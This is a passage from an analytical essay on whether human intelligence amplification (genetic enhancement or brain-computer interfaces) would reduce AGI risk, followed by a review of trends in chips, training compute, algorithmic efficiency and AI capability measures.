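- Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk.
- It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest.
- So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

This is a version of the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose bias towards the status quo. Under the test, anyone who objects to increasing a quantity but would not like to decrease it either should explain why the present amount is best.

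For AI risk, the first line is doubtful. AGI is hard to build, and much less clever people might never manage it, which would keep them safe from this risk even though they would be worse at solving most other problems. Risk may therefore rise with intelligence at first, as people become able to build AGI, and fall later, as they become able to build it safely. If today's humans are between those two points, making people either less intelligent or much more intelligent could reduce the risk, while a modest gain could increase it. The reversal test does not show whether people are above or below the level of intelligence at which the risk peaks.

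Part 2 is an argument against the second line of the proof. Societies have adapted their laws and institutions to people as they are, so it may be no coincidence if today's level of intelligence is relatively safe. A sudden change in intelligence could disrupt those institutions, including the ones that might regulate AI. But this is mainly a reason not to change quickly, since institutions that adapted to the present level could adapt to a higher one if they had time.

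### Do good outcomes need more insight?

Benson-Tilsen's other main argument is that good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient with a knife, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Causing a nuclear meltdown is easier than getting useful power from nuclear material. He thinks the same is true of AI, and that AGI is even harder to get right because a mistake on the first attempt would leave nobody to try again. Because good outcomes need more ideas, he concludes that extra brainpower will help them more than it helps bad ones.

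The conclusion does not follow from the difficulty alone. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI needs 20 more years of research and alignment needs 30. If smarter researchers double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 10 years and alignment in 15. Dangerous AGI still comes first, and governments have 10 fewer years to stop it. Alignment comes first only if its research speeds up more than one and a half times as much as AGI research. Benson-Tilsen also says in part 2 that an equal speed-up would not improve alignment's chances in the race.

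He also gives reasons to expect alignment to speed up less. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments and divide the work easily, and a new training method can often improve many different systems. Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment researchers cannot study the most important problems until AGI exists, and that much of their progress consists of learning which approaches cannot work. Each of them has to understand most of those dead ends before doing anything useful, so adding people helps less. Alignment may also depend more on patience and humility, which IQ tests do not measure.

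The calculation changes if alignment is too hard for anyone now alive. Today's researchers would then fail even with 300 years to work on it, but more intelligent people could eventually succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether today's researchers could solve alignment given enough time, and nobody has a good way to find out in advance.

If it is out of reach, the size of the gain matters a lot. Benson-Tilsen suggests in part 2 that alignment benefits most from a few extremely clever people, while AI capabilities research also benefits from larger numbers of fairly clever ones. A modest improvement in intelligence might then mostly speed up the dangerous research.

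The shape of the bell curve weakens this worry a little, because even a moderate rise in everyone's IQ would produce the largest proportional increases at the highest scores. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, about 17 times as many people would score above today's 145, and about 43 times as many above today's 160. But this assumes that everyone gains equally, which no early technology is likely to achieve.

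In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen recommended amplification to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. One reader replied that removing lead from people's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen said that this would be fantastic if true, but that he mainly wanted more people at the very top, and that the same lead can be removed only once. Another reader thought that the world already has plenty of good ideas and needs more people able to carry them out. Benson-Tilsen thought that it probably lacks both. If the second reader is right, a few more geniuses would help less than Benson-Tilsen and Hsu expect.

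### What would the smarter people choose to do?

The benefit of having cleverer people also depends on what they decide to work on. Part 1 suggests that more intelligent leaders of AI research would see the danger and stop. Most of them do not want to die, and Benson-Tilsen thinks cleverer people find it easier to take a distant danger seriously. He adds that researchers now dismiss warnings by telling themselves the critics don't understand AI. Doing so would be harder if the critics were obviously cleverer and knew more about AI than they did.

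A reader of part 2 objected that about 11 million people already have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on AI risk, and concluded that intelligence does little for "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most. Another reader pointed out that the figure was wrongly calculated by applying the average and spread of IQ in rich countries to the whole world. Revised estimates ranged from one million to about 7.5 million, though the objection does not depend on the exact number. But few people of any ability change careers to work on a new danger, so the shortage may reflect habit and salaries as much as poor judgement. It does at least suggest that intelligence alone does not lead people to work on AI risk.

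Money and status now draw clever people towards building AI. Part 2 warns that children with enhanced intelligence would grow up hearing that AI is dangerous but also seeing how well AI work pays. Part 1 suggests that millions of geniuses curing diseases could make AGI seem less necessary, but part 2 notes that AI companies might hurry to finish before the geniuses could replace or stop them.

Benson-Tilsen answers objections of this kind by saying that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it will take more brainpower. This argument proves too much, because it would work against any harm that enhanced people might do, however large. It also gets the order wrong, because society would have to fix the incentives before those people chose their careers.

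A halt to AI development would answer much of the objection, because cleverer people could not then help companies train larger models. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares insist on a halt. But part 2 distinguishes this "Red" research, which needs enormous data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and needs only ordinary computers. Somebody working on a theory at home is harder for governments to find than a data centre, which they can detect by its demand for electricity and chips. Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to help Blue research more than Red, because Blue research depends more on difficult ideas.

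A long halt could therefore become harder to maintain as people became cleverer. New theories might reduce the computing that AGI needs to a level regulators could not detect. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that regulation would speed up to match. Persuading voters and negotiating treaties take patient work more than brilliance, and most of the people involved would be too old to have benefited from the technology.

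### The values of enhanced people

Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhanced humans would be much safer than AI because humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and other people could usually understand their reasons. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, disagreed, arguing that the hard part of alignment is making a mind more intelligent without changing what it wants, and that nobody knows how to do that with humans either.

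That objection applies mainly to adults. An adult whose intelligence suddenly increased might lose values that they and others cared about. Somebody enhanced as an embryo has no earlier values to lose and would acquire values while growing up, as other children do. Very intelligent people already exist, and they seem to vary in kindness and honesty about as much as anyone else. This is some reassurance about gains within the range that people have already reached, but little about people much more intelligent than von Neumann.

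Enhanced people could also be dangerous even with ordinary human values. One reader of *New cause area* feared them more than AI, because tribal loyalty and strong emotions drive human behaviour. Part 2 compares enhancement to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. If genetic technology raises IQ without raising wisdom, people might become better at building dangerous things but no better at deciding whether to build them.

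The same reader suggested offering free enhancement to people who also agreed to a moral improvement, such as greater empathy. But somebody would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and the reader admitted that this could become paternalistic. Benson-Tilsen expects IQ enhancement to come first, because IQ is easier to measure than wisdom and therefore easier to increase.

Other readers worried more about how people would treat one another. One argued that discrimination and atrocities follow when one group regards another as genetically inferior, and that enhancement would create new divisions of this kind. Another wanted effective altruists to condemn eugenics outright because of its history of oppression and genocide. Benson-Tilsen says he opposes coercion and wants parents to make their own choices. He also expects enhanced children to vary so much that no clear line would separate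 them from others. This expectation is more plausible for small gains than for the very large ones he hopes for.

He wants the technology to be cheap and available to everyone, partly to stop a small class from keeping it for themselves. But wide access would remove one of the safeguards that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, which is selecting the people whose intelligence is increased. They would choose visibly altruistic researchers, increase their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Even then they think it reasonable to worry about an attempt to seize power. A government could select the institution's staff, but if any parent could use the technology, it could not select everyone else who became cleverer, and some of those people might prefer to build AI.

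## The case for joining brains to computers instead

In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) rejected genetic engineering as a way to keep pace with AI but welcomed a direct connection between brains and computers, which he called "reasonable, desirable and inevitable". But he did not expect the connection to keep people level with machines for long.

### Kurzweil's reply to Hawking

Children engineered in 2001 would have come of age in 2019, before machines had clearly surpassed people, so Kurzweil was too pessimistic when he objected that engineered children would take too long to grow up. His second objection was that a brain built from DNA's instructions would always be slow and limited compared with an AI. This applies even to gene therapy for adults, which would avoid the wait but leave the patient with such a brain. He said electronic circuits were 100 million times as fast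 as the connections between neurons.

Raw speed is a poor measure of intelligence. Electronics were already faster than brains in 2001, when computers could not hold a sensible conversation. Kurzweil argued that machines would exploit their speed once they had mastered human kinds of thinking. That is a good reason to expect machines to eventually surpass brains, but we can't infer from it how much brains could improve in the meantime.

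Kurzweil also argued from the size of the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes, or only about 23 million once the repetition is removed. That was less than Microsoft Word. He concluded that DNA fixes the brain's basic architecture and that tinkering could not overcome its limits. But he also said that the brain is millions of times more complex than the genome that specifies it. If so, a small change in the genome could have a large effect on the brain. Hsu's proposal, in any case, relies on variants that people already carry and needs no new architecture.

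Kurzweil recommended making the connection with nanobots, microscopic robots that would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with neurons and with each other. He expected them to add trillions of connections to the hundred trillion the brain already has. He thought even this would keep people level with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. He cited Hans Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological.

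Kurzweil gave no calculation, but his assumptions lead to roughly that date. Suppose someone connects their brain to an equally powerful computer, whose power then doubles every year. After n doublings, the brain supplies 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) of the total power. Its share falls to about a thousandth after ten years and a hundred-thousandth after about 17, when the computer supplies Moravec's 99.999 percent. With a two-year doubling time, reaching that share would take about 33 years.

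However, this is only the brain's share of the computing, and its share of the influence may be very different. Someone who decides what a research institute works on has a large influence on it while doing very little of its thinking. Whether a brain could direct a vastly more powerful computer in the same way depends partly on how much information can pass between them.

### From electrode to command

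A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode placed close to a neuron can detect. BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals, uses silicon chips smaller than a contact lens, each with 96 electrodes. According to Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026), surgeons place the chips in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA* (2026) reports that the implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair.

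Synchron, a company in Brooklyn, avoids brain surgery. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) describes the company's device as a mesh tube that doctors insert through the jugular vein and guide to a blood vessel over the motor cortex.

The electrodes only record voltages, so software has to infer the intended movement from them. Social Capital, an investment firm, describes a calibration session of about 20 minutes in which a Neuralink user imagines particular movements while the software learns the pattern of activity that goes with each. A simple decoder gives each electrode's firing rate one weight for horizontal movement and another for vertical, then adds up the weighted rates to get the cursor's speed and direction. Calibration finds the weights that best reproduce the movements the user was trying to make.

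This works for paralysed people because the motor cortex still produces the patterns for moving a hand that no longer responds. Speech decoders apply the same idea to the patterns for moving the mouth and tongue. In both cases the person does the thinking, and the software then recovers the intention they have formed.

### What the human trials have achieved

Neuralink has by far the most participants among the companies. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it had worked with more than 30 by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which gathers evidence for approval to sell a device. The trial will involve people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The FDA has not approved the implant itself.

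Synchron gave its first device to ten people, who used it to send messages, browse the internet and shop. It began testing a second version with fewer electrodes in spring 2026 but paused the trial because the cable carrying signals from the implant did not work well enough. The company said it had found no safety problem.

A third company, Paradromics, completed its first long-term implantation in June 2026. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the participant, a woman with a motor neuron disease, had used the implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company recorded speech-related activity on hundreds of channels and found distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. This finding could eventually help people who cannot attempt to speak.

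BrainGate has the longest track record. Its researchers reviewed 20 arrays in 14 people, which had recorded signals for up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6 percent of the electrodes detected individual neurons, and that share fell by only seven percentage points over the recording period. Paradromics' *Proven Longevity and Decoding Accuracy With Connexus® BCI* also credits BrainGate with a speech implant that a man with ALS used at home for nearly two years, with over 99 percent of words correct. Two other participants typed by thought at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

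Developers often report an interface's speed in bits per second. A user who correctly chose one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second would reach ten bits a second. In 2017 the best of three volunteers in a Stanford University study reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first participant had reached 4.61 by March 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. By January 2026 another had passed ten, and some participants could type 40 words a minute, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

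The rise from 3.7 to ten bits a second took almost nine years, which is a doubling time of about six years. The tests were not identical, so this figure is rough, but the pace is far slower than Moore's Law. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", but it has not yet done so.

Neuralink says that an able-bodied person using a mouse averages eight to ten bits a second, so its best participants can control a cursor about as well as someone with a working hand. That is a major gain for people who are paralysed, but someone who can already use a mouse would gain almost nothing. These trials aimed to restore communication and control, and none of the results described here shows a participant reasoning better or solving harder problems.

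### Would a faster connection help?

More electrodes may not make the connection much faster. The BrainGate review found that decoding quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 1,000 electrodes to a million would add only about as much quality as going from one to 1,000. The finding comes from people moving a cursor using small arrays in one part of the brain, so it may not apply to larger implants that cover several regions.

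The brain could also be the bottleneck. Paradromics discusses an estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour expresses only about ten. If people can't make deliberate choices faster than that, most of a better implant's capacity would go unused. The company replies that ten bits a second can't capture everything people do. Speaking, for example, means coordinating over 100 muscles and choosing from tens of thousands of words.

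The muscle movements in speech give this reply little support, because most of them follow automatically once the speaker has chosen a word. The choice of words supports it better. Picking one word out of 30,000 conveys at most 15 bits, and people say two or three words a second, so speech could carry up to about 45 bits a second. The real figure is lower because listeners can guess many of the words. The estimate of ten bits a second may be somewhat too low, but speech gives no reason to think that people could consciously send thousands.

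Paradromics reports that its implant has transmitted more than 200 bits a second in preclinical benchmark tests, 10 to 20 times the rates in BrainGate's and Neuralink's human trials. This is good evidence that hardware need not limit the transmission rate, but it does not show that a person could produce 200 bits of useful instructions every second.

The senses already provide a very fast connection from computer to person. People can look at a page much faster than they can understand it, so to make anyone cleverer, an implant would have to help with the understanding.

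### Benson-Tilsen's objection

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours genetic methods, thinks this is where brain-computer interfaces fail. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he writes that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so adding millions of them would do a lot of damage. Real synapses carry signals and adjustments in both directions, which may be important for learning, and electrodes don't reproduce this.

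His most basic objection is that nobody knows what the computer should do. Even with a million perfect electrodes, a programmer would still have to write code that takes in signals from a thinking brain and returns something that improves the thinking, and no one understands thinking well enough to do that.

Benson-Tilsen does not derive the figure of a million. It is a reasonable guess, since a single optic nerve has about a million fibres. How long implants would take to reach it depends heavily on which trend continues. BrainGate's arrays had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's implant had 1,024 in 2024, so the number doubled about every six years. At that pace, an implant would have a million electrodes in the early 2080s.

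Neuralink plans to add channels much faster. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives the company's targets as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. At that pace the number would double about every eight months and, if the pace continued, reach a million by about 2032. But in late November 2026, Expansión still described an implant with 1,024 channels.

Developers can also point to evidence that implants last. Paradromics (2026) reports more than four years of stable recordings from two sheep, which have stayed healthy, and BrainGate's results in people are even more impressive. But stable recordings do not refute the claim about dead neurons, because an electrode can keep recording from the neurons that survived its insertion. Some implants have also been unstable. Several threads came out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant within weeks, and the company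 had to change its software to restore his cursor control.

A healthy person would also have to accept the risks of surgery. A 2023 safety report on 14 BrainGate participants listed 68 adverse events related to the device, mostly skin irritation, and six serious ones linked to the device or the operation. None caused permanent additional disability. Neuralink claims its device has caused no serious adverse events. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that the studies are small, their participants sometimes overlap and long-term monitoring is incomplete. These risks may not be worth taking for an uncertain gain in intelligence, even if they are worth taking to regain speech. Still, Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the technology is safe.

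The developers want to use the implants to connect people to AI. Paradromics' founder, Matt Angle, says the company is building "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI", and expects users to query and control AI models more effectively. This avoids Benson-Tilsen's problem of having to write code that improves a brain's own thinking, because the AI does the extra thinking. But a healthy person can already query an AI by typing or talking, so the implant would add only convenience and perhaps some speed.

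A more ambitious reply is that machine learning could find the missing code, much as it has produced AI systems that their builders do not understand. Neuralink has made some progress toward this. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company trained models on its participants' recordings and transferred a model from one participant to another. The transferred model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder, even with 99 percent of its weights frozen.

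However, decoding has an advantage over enhancement. When a user tries to move a cursor to a target, the software can use the target's position to correct its mistakes. Nobody can supply the correct signal for giving someone a better idea. Researchers could try many signals and keep those that improved test results, but each trial would be slow and would have to be run on a person's brain.

Benson-Tilsen would rather use electrodes to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, either between distant regions of one brain or between two people. He argues that neurons already organise themselves usefully when connected, so engineers would not need to understand the signals. Linking two people might need a hundred times fewer connections than linking regions within one brain, which would put it within reach of Neuralink's next targets. He is not confident that it would make anyone much better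 at solving difficult problems.

### Who would be doing the thinking?

Kurzweil was not very worried that the biological share of intelligence would become trivial, because he regarded all machine intelligence as derived from human intelligence and the merger as the next step for a "human-technology civilization". By that standard, an AI with no human attached would also count as human progress, so his view gives no reason to prefer merging with machines to being replaced by them.

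A more useful test is to change one part of the pair and see how much the work changes. If a better AI model improves the work greatly, while a different person with the implant makes little difference, most of the intelligence is in the machine. An implant that strengthened the links between someone's own brain regions would give the opposite result, because the neurons would still do the thinking and the work would depend on whose they were.

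By this test, connecting a person to a powerful AI through today's implants would be machine intelligence with a human attached. The person might still have an important role in choosing goals and rejecting bad ideas. But Kitamura's limit on genuine consent would constrain that role, because a person cannot exchange more information with the machine than the brain can process. The limit assumes that the brain itself must do the crucial thinking. An enthusiast for merging might dispute that assumption, but it is reasonable for anyone who wants people to stay in charge.

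The brain's slowness proved little about intelligence, but it is a handicap when a person works with an AI. Suppose the two take an hour to finish a task, including six minutes of the person's thinking. Even if the AI became infinitely fast, the task would still take six minutes, so the pair could never become more than ten times faster. An AI working alone has no such limit. People could reduce the delay by checking less of the AI's work, but they would then have less control over what it did.

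## Whether computing still improves at the Moore's Law pace

Forecasters who rely on Moore's Law usually assume that computers double in power every 18 months or every two years, which means growing by a factor of 1.59 or 1.41 a year. Recent growth in different parts of computing ranges from a factor of about 1.07 a year to more than five, so the assumption can greatly overestimate or underestimate growth.

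### Transistors

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. In 2025, when it was about to start volume production with its N2 process, it announced that the next major process, A14, would follow in 2028 and fit over 20 percent more logic, the circuits that compute, into the same area. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) confirmed the following spring that N2 was in production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives A14's density gain as 1.23 times for logic and 1.2 times for a typical whole chip, which also contains memory and analogue circuits.

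If density doubled every two years, it would increase 2.8-fold over those three years. At TSMC's planned rate, doubling would take ten or eleven years. For the smaller steps in between, TSMC (2026) plans a version of N2 for 2028 with 2 to 3 percent more logic, and a version of A14 for 2029 that takes up 6 percent less area. These are targets for processes that don't exist yet, but a manufacturer trying to attract customers has little reason to understate them.

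Strictly, Moore's Law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and growth in that number has held up better. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives 3,500 transistors for the best chips of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022, a doubling almost exactly every two years. According to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026), Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion, up from 208 billion in its predecessor, Blackwell. From the best chips of 2022 to Rubin, the count doubled about every 2.6 years.

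But Rubin consists of two chips joined in one package, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print. TSMC already makes packages with room for 5.5 times the maximum printable area and plans to reach 14 times in 2028. Manufacturers can therefore keep transistor counts rising by adding silicon, but they have to pay for each extra piece.

Moore's original argument was about cost. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Google's Milind Shah, who found that a fixed number of logic circuits costs more to make than it did in 2012. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Bajarin (2026) agrees that years ago the cost per transistor stopped falling by much, and finds that it is now rising.

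How fast the cost of a transistor is changing depends on what TSMC charges for wafers, the discs of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips, and reports differ. TechSpot put the price of a wafer made with TSMC's N2 process at about $30,000, or 50 percent more than the previous generation. PhoneArena reported a rise of only 10 to 20 percent. TSMC's later A14 process will make transistors cheaper than N2 does only if the price of a wafer rises by less than about 20 percent.

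### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

Shrinking transistors used to make chips faster as well as denser. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k, it can switch k times as often. The power it uses is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency, so power falls by a factor of k². Since k² as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

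This relationship, Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor that switches k times as often uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with k² times as many transistors gives off k² times the heat.

Chip designers responded by nearly freezing clock speeds and putting several processors on each chip. The 18-month version of Moore's Law had assumed that clock speeds would keep rising, so it lost its original justification about twenty years ago. Energy efficiency still improves, but slowly. *Data on AI Models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports a 12-fold gain for AI hardware over ten years, or a doubling about every 2.8 years.

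### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the one measure that still fits the popular versions of Moore's Law. Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years).

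Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Three years with one big jump would be weak evidence of a trend on their own, but a longer comparison shows the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It therefore gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar, again a doubling every 1.7 years.

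Computation keeps getting cheaper even though transistors don't, partly because silicon is a small part of an AI chip's price. Nvidia's H100 sold for between $26,000 and $30,000 from 2023 to 2025. By TechSpot's figures, a whole wafer of the kind it uses costs about $15,000, and a wafer yields dozens of chips. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, design and a large profit. Designers have also devoted more of each chip to the multiplications that neural networks need. Such gains can run out, as Moore found in 1975, when his engineers had little wasted space left to remove.

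Cheaper suppliers could also improve performance per dollar. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The comparison favors Google, because Epoch counts what the company pays its manufacturing partners rather than what an outside customer would pay. Still, it suggests that competition could lower prices considerably without better technology, though this would be a one-time gain for buyers.

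### Training compute

The compute used to train leading AI models has grown much faster than any of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for language models since 2020 at five times a year (with a range of four to six), or a doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is about 10,000-fold, compared with about sevenfold if compute had doubled every two years.

Growth rates multiply, so dividing the total growth between them requires logarithms. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a doubling every two years could account for log 1.41 / log 5, or about 21 percent, of that growth. A doubling every 18 months could account for log 1.59 / log 5, or 29 percent. If training compute grew fourfold or sixfold a year instead, the share could be anywhere from 19 to 33 percent. At least two-thirds of the growth must therefore come from something other than the Moore's Law pace.

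Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Range (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

Together these come to 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch lacks some figures for some models. The growth in chip speed exactly matches a doubling every two years, but transistors may not have doubled that often, since chips can also speed up by using coarser arithmetic. *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold saving in power over ten years to coarser number formats.

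Larger clusters and longer runs cost more, and *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, which is fairly close to the figures for AI chips. By this estimate, higher spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for the other 22 percent. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but even at that rate spending would account for more than half of the growth.

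Training compute has grown faster than Moore's Law mainly because companies decided to buy more of it. Nobody could have predicted those decisions by extrapolating from past improvements in chips.

### Better algorithms

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with a range of two to six times. Training compute grows fivefold each year, so a threefold efficiency gain brings the combined growth to the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year with unchanged algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling every two years would account for about an eighth of that growth.

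Prices offer a partial check on the pace of improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected past and present prices for running AI models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper chips can account for a factor of only about 1.5, which leaves a factor of three to seven for better algorithms and anything else that lowers prices, such as competition between AI companies.

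Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models. Each new ability may cost more than the last, even though existing abilities become cheap very quickly. A forecast of when machines will first match people depends on the cost of new abilities, and predicting when they will be cheap enough to replace people depends on how fast that cost then falls.

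### The ability of AI systems

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by six points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Like IQ, the index has no natural zero, so its growth can't be expressed as a doubling time.

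METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with a zero, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level, so nobody knows whether the trend has continued.

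| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor density | 2025–2028 | 1.06–1.07× | 10–11 years | TSMC's targets |
| Transistors per package | 2022–2026 | 1.3× | 2.6 years | Two data points |
| Transistors per dollar | Since 2012 | None, or a fall | None | Disputed wafer prices |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.36–1.66× |
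| Training compute | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 4–6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Recent trend | 3× | 7.6 months | 2–6× |
| Length of task completed (METR) | Since 2024 | About 8–17× | 3–4 months | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| ECI score | Since September 2024 | 14 points | Not applicable | Arbitrary scale |

Progress may also have sped up recently for a reason unrelated to hardware. Globaia summarises an October 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI helping the researchers, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If METR is right, even an accurate forecast of training compute would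 not have predicted the speed-up.

### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad expects improvement in AI to slow because he thinks research is like fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. His example from computing comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's Law going by increasing its effort 18-fold, doubling it about every ten years. Thorstad said this could not last, and TSMC's plans suggest that he was right about transistors.

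He gives two reasons to doubt that AI researchers will escape the problem. The first is that the easy discoveries are gone, no matter who is looking for the next one. The second is that the slowest step limits the whole process, just as a person's thinking time limits how fast a person and an AI can work together. Building chip factories and power stations, for example, may stay slow.

The record of 2025 and 2026 is consistent with all of this. AI has advanced quickly while companies have rapidly increased their spending, the same pattern Bloom found in semiconductors, but much faster. Returns to each dollar could already be falling. The record does show, however, that diminishing returns need not slow progress while inputs grow fast enough, and Thorstad's argument includes no date when they will stop growing that fast.

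Thorstad was also criticizing a stronger claim than steady progress. One model he discusses, from Nick Bostrom, has intelligence growing a thousandfold in under 18 months and approaching infinity soon after. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 extrapolation in which the human population became infinite in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the population is a little over eight billion. This is a good reason to distrust a curve that heads for infinity, but finite growth can still take machines far beyond human intelligence.

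Thorstad's last argument is that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computation have produced roughly linear improvements. He noted that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that consistently grows exponentially, and said that none had done so.

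METR's task length now looks like such a measure. Yet the same models improve in a straight line on the ECI, so the choice of scale matters here, as it did for chess ratings, and neither scale is obviously right. Doubling task length from one hour to two may be easier or harder than doubling it from one week to two. But the ECI rose faster after September 2024, and Epoch reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, which weakens the idea that the ECI's slope is a fixed consequence of computing power.

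### Large gains in computing, small changes in life

Edward Felten made a different objection in CITP's 2018 series on the singularity. He wrote that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. People have to turn computation into something they value, such as better health, and each doubling seems to help less than the one before.

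The newest evidence partly supports him. AI use is spreading quickly in research. *Data Insights* reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution. Effects on the public are harder to find. Polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, even though new models had become much better at hacking.

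Felten's objection is a better argument against a sudden transformation of society than against machines surpassing people. A machine could outperform every living mathematician while most people's lives stayed much the same, at least for a while. His ten-billion-fold gain also came mostly from machines that could do only what programmers spelled out, so it may be a poor guide to machines that can find uses for their own computing power.

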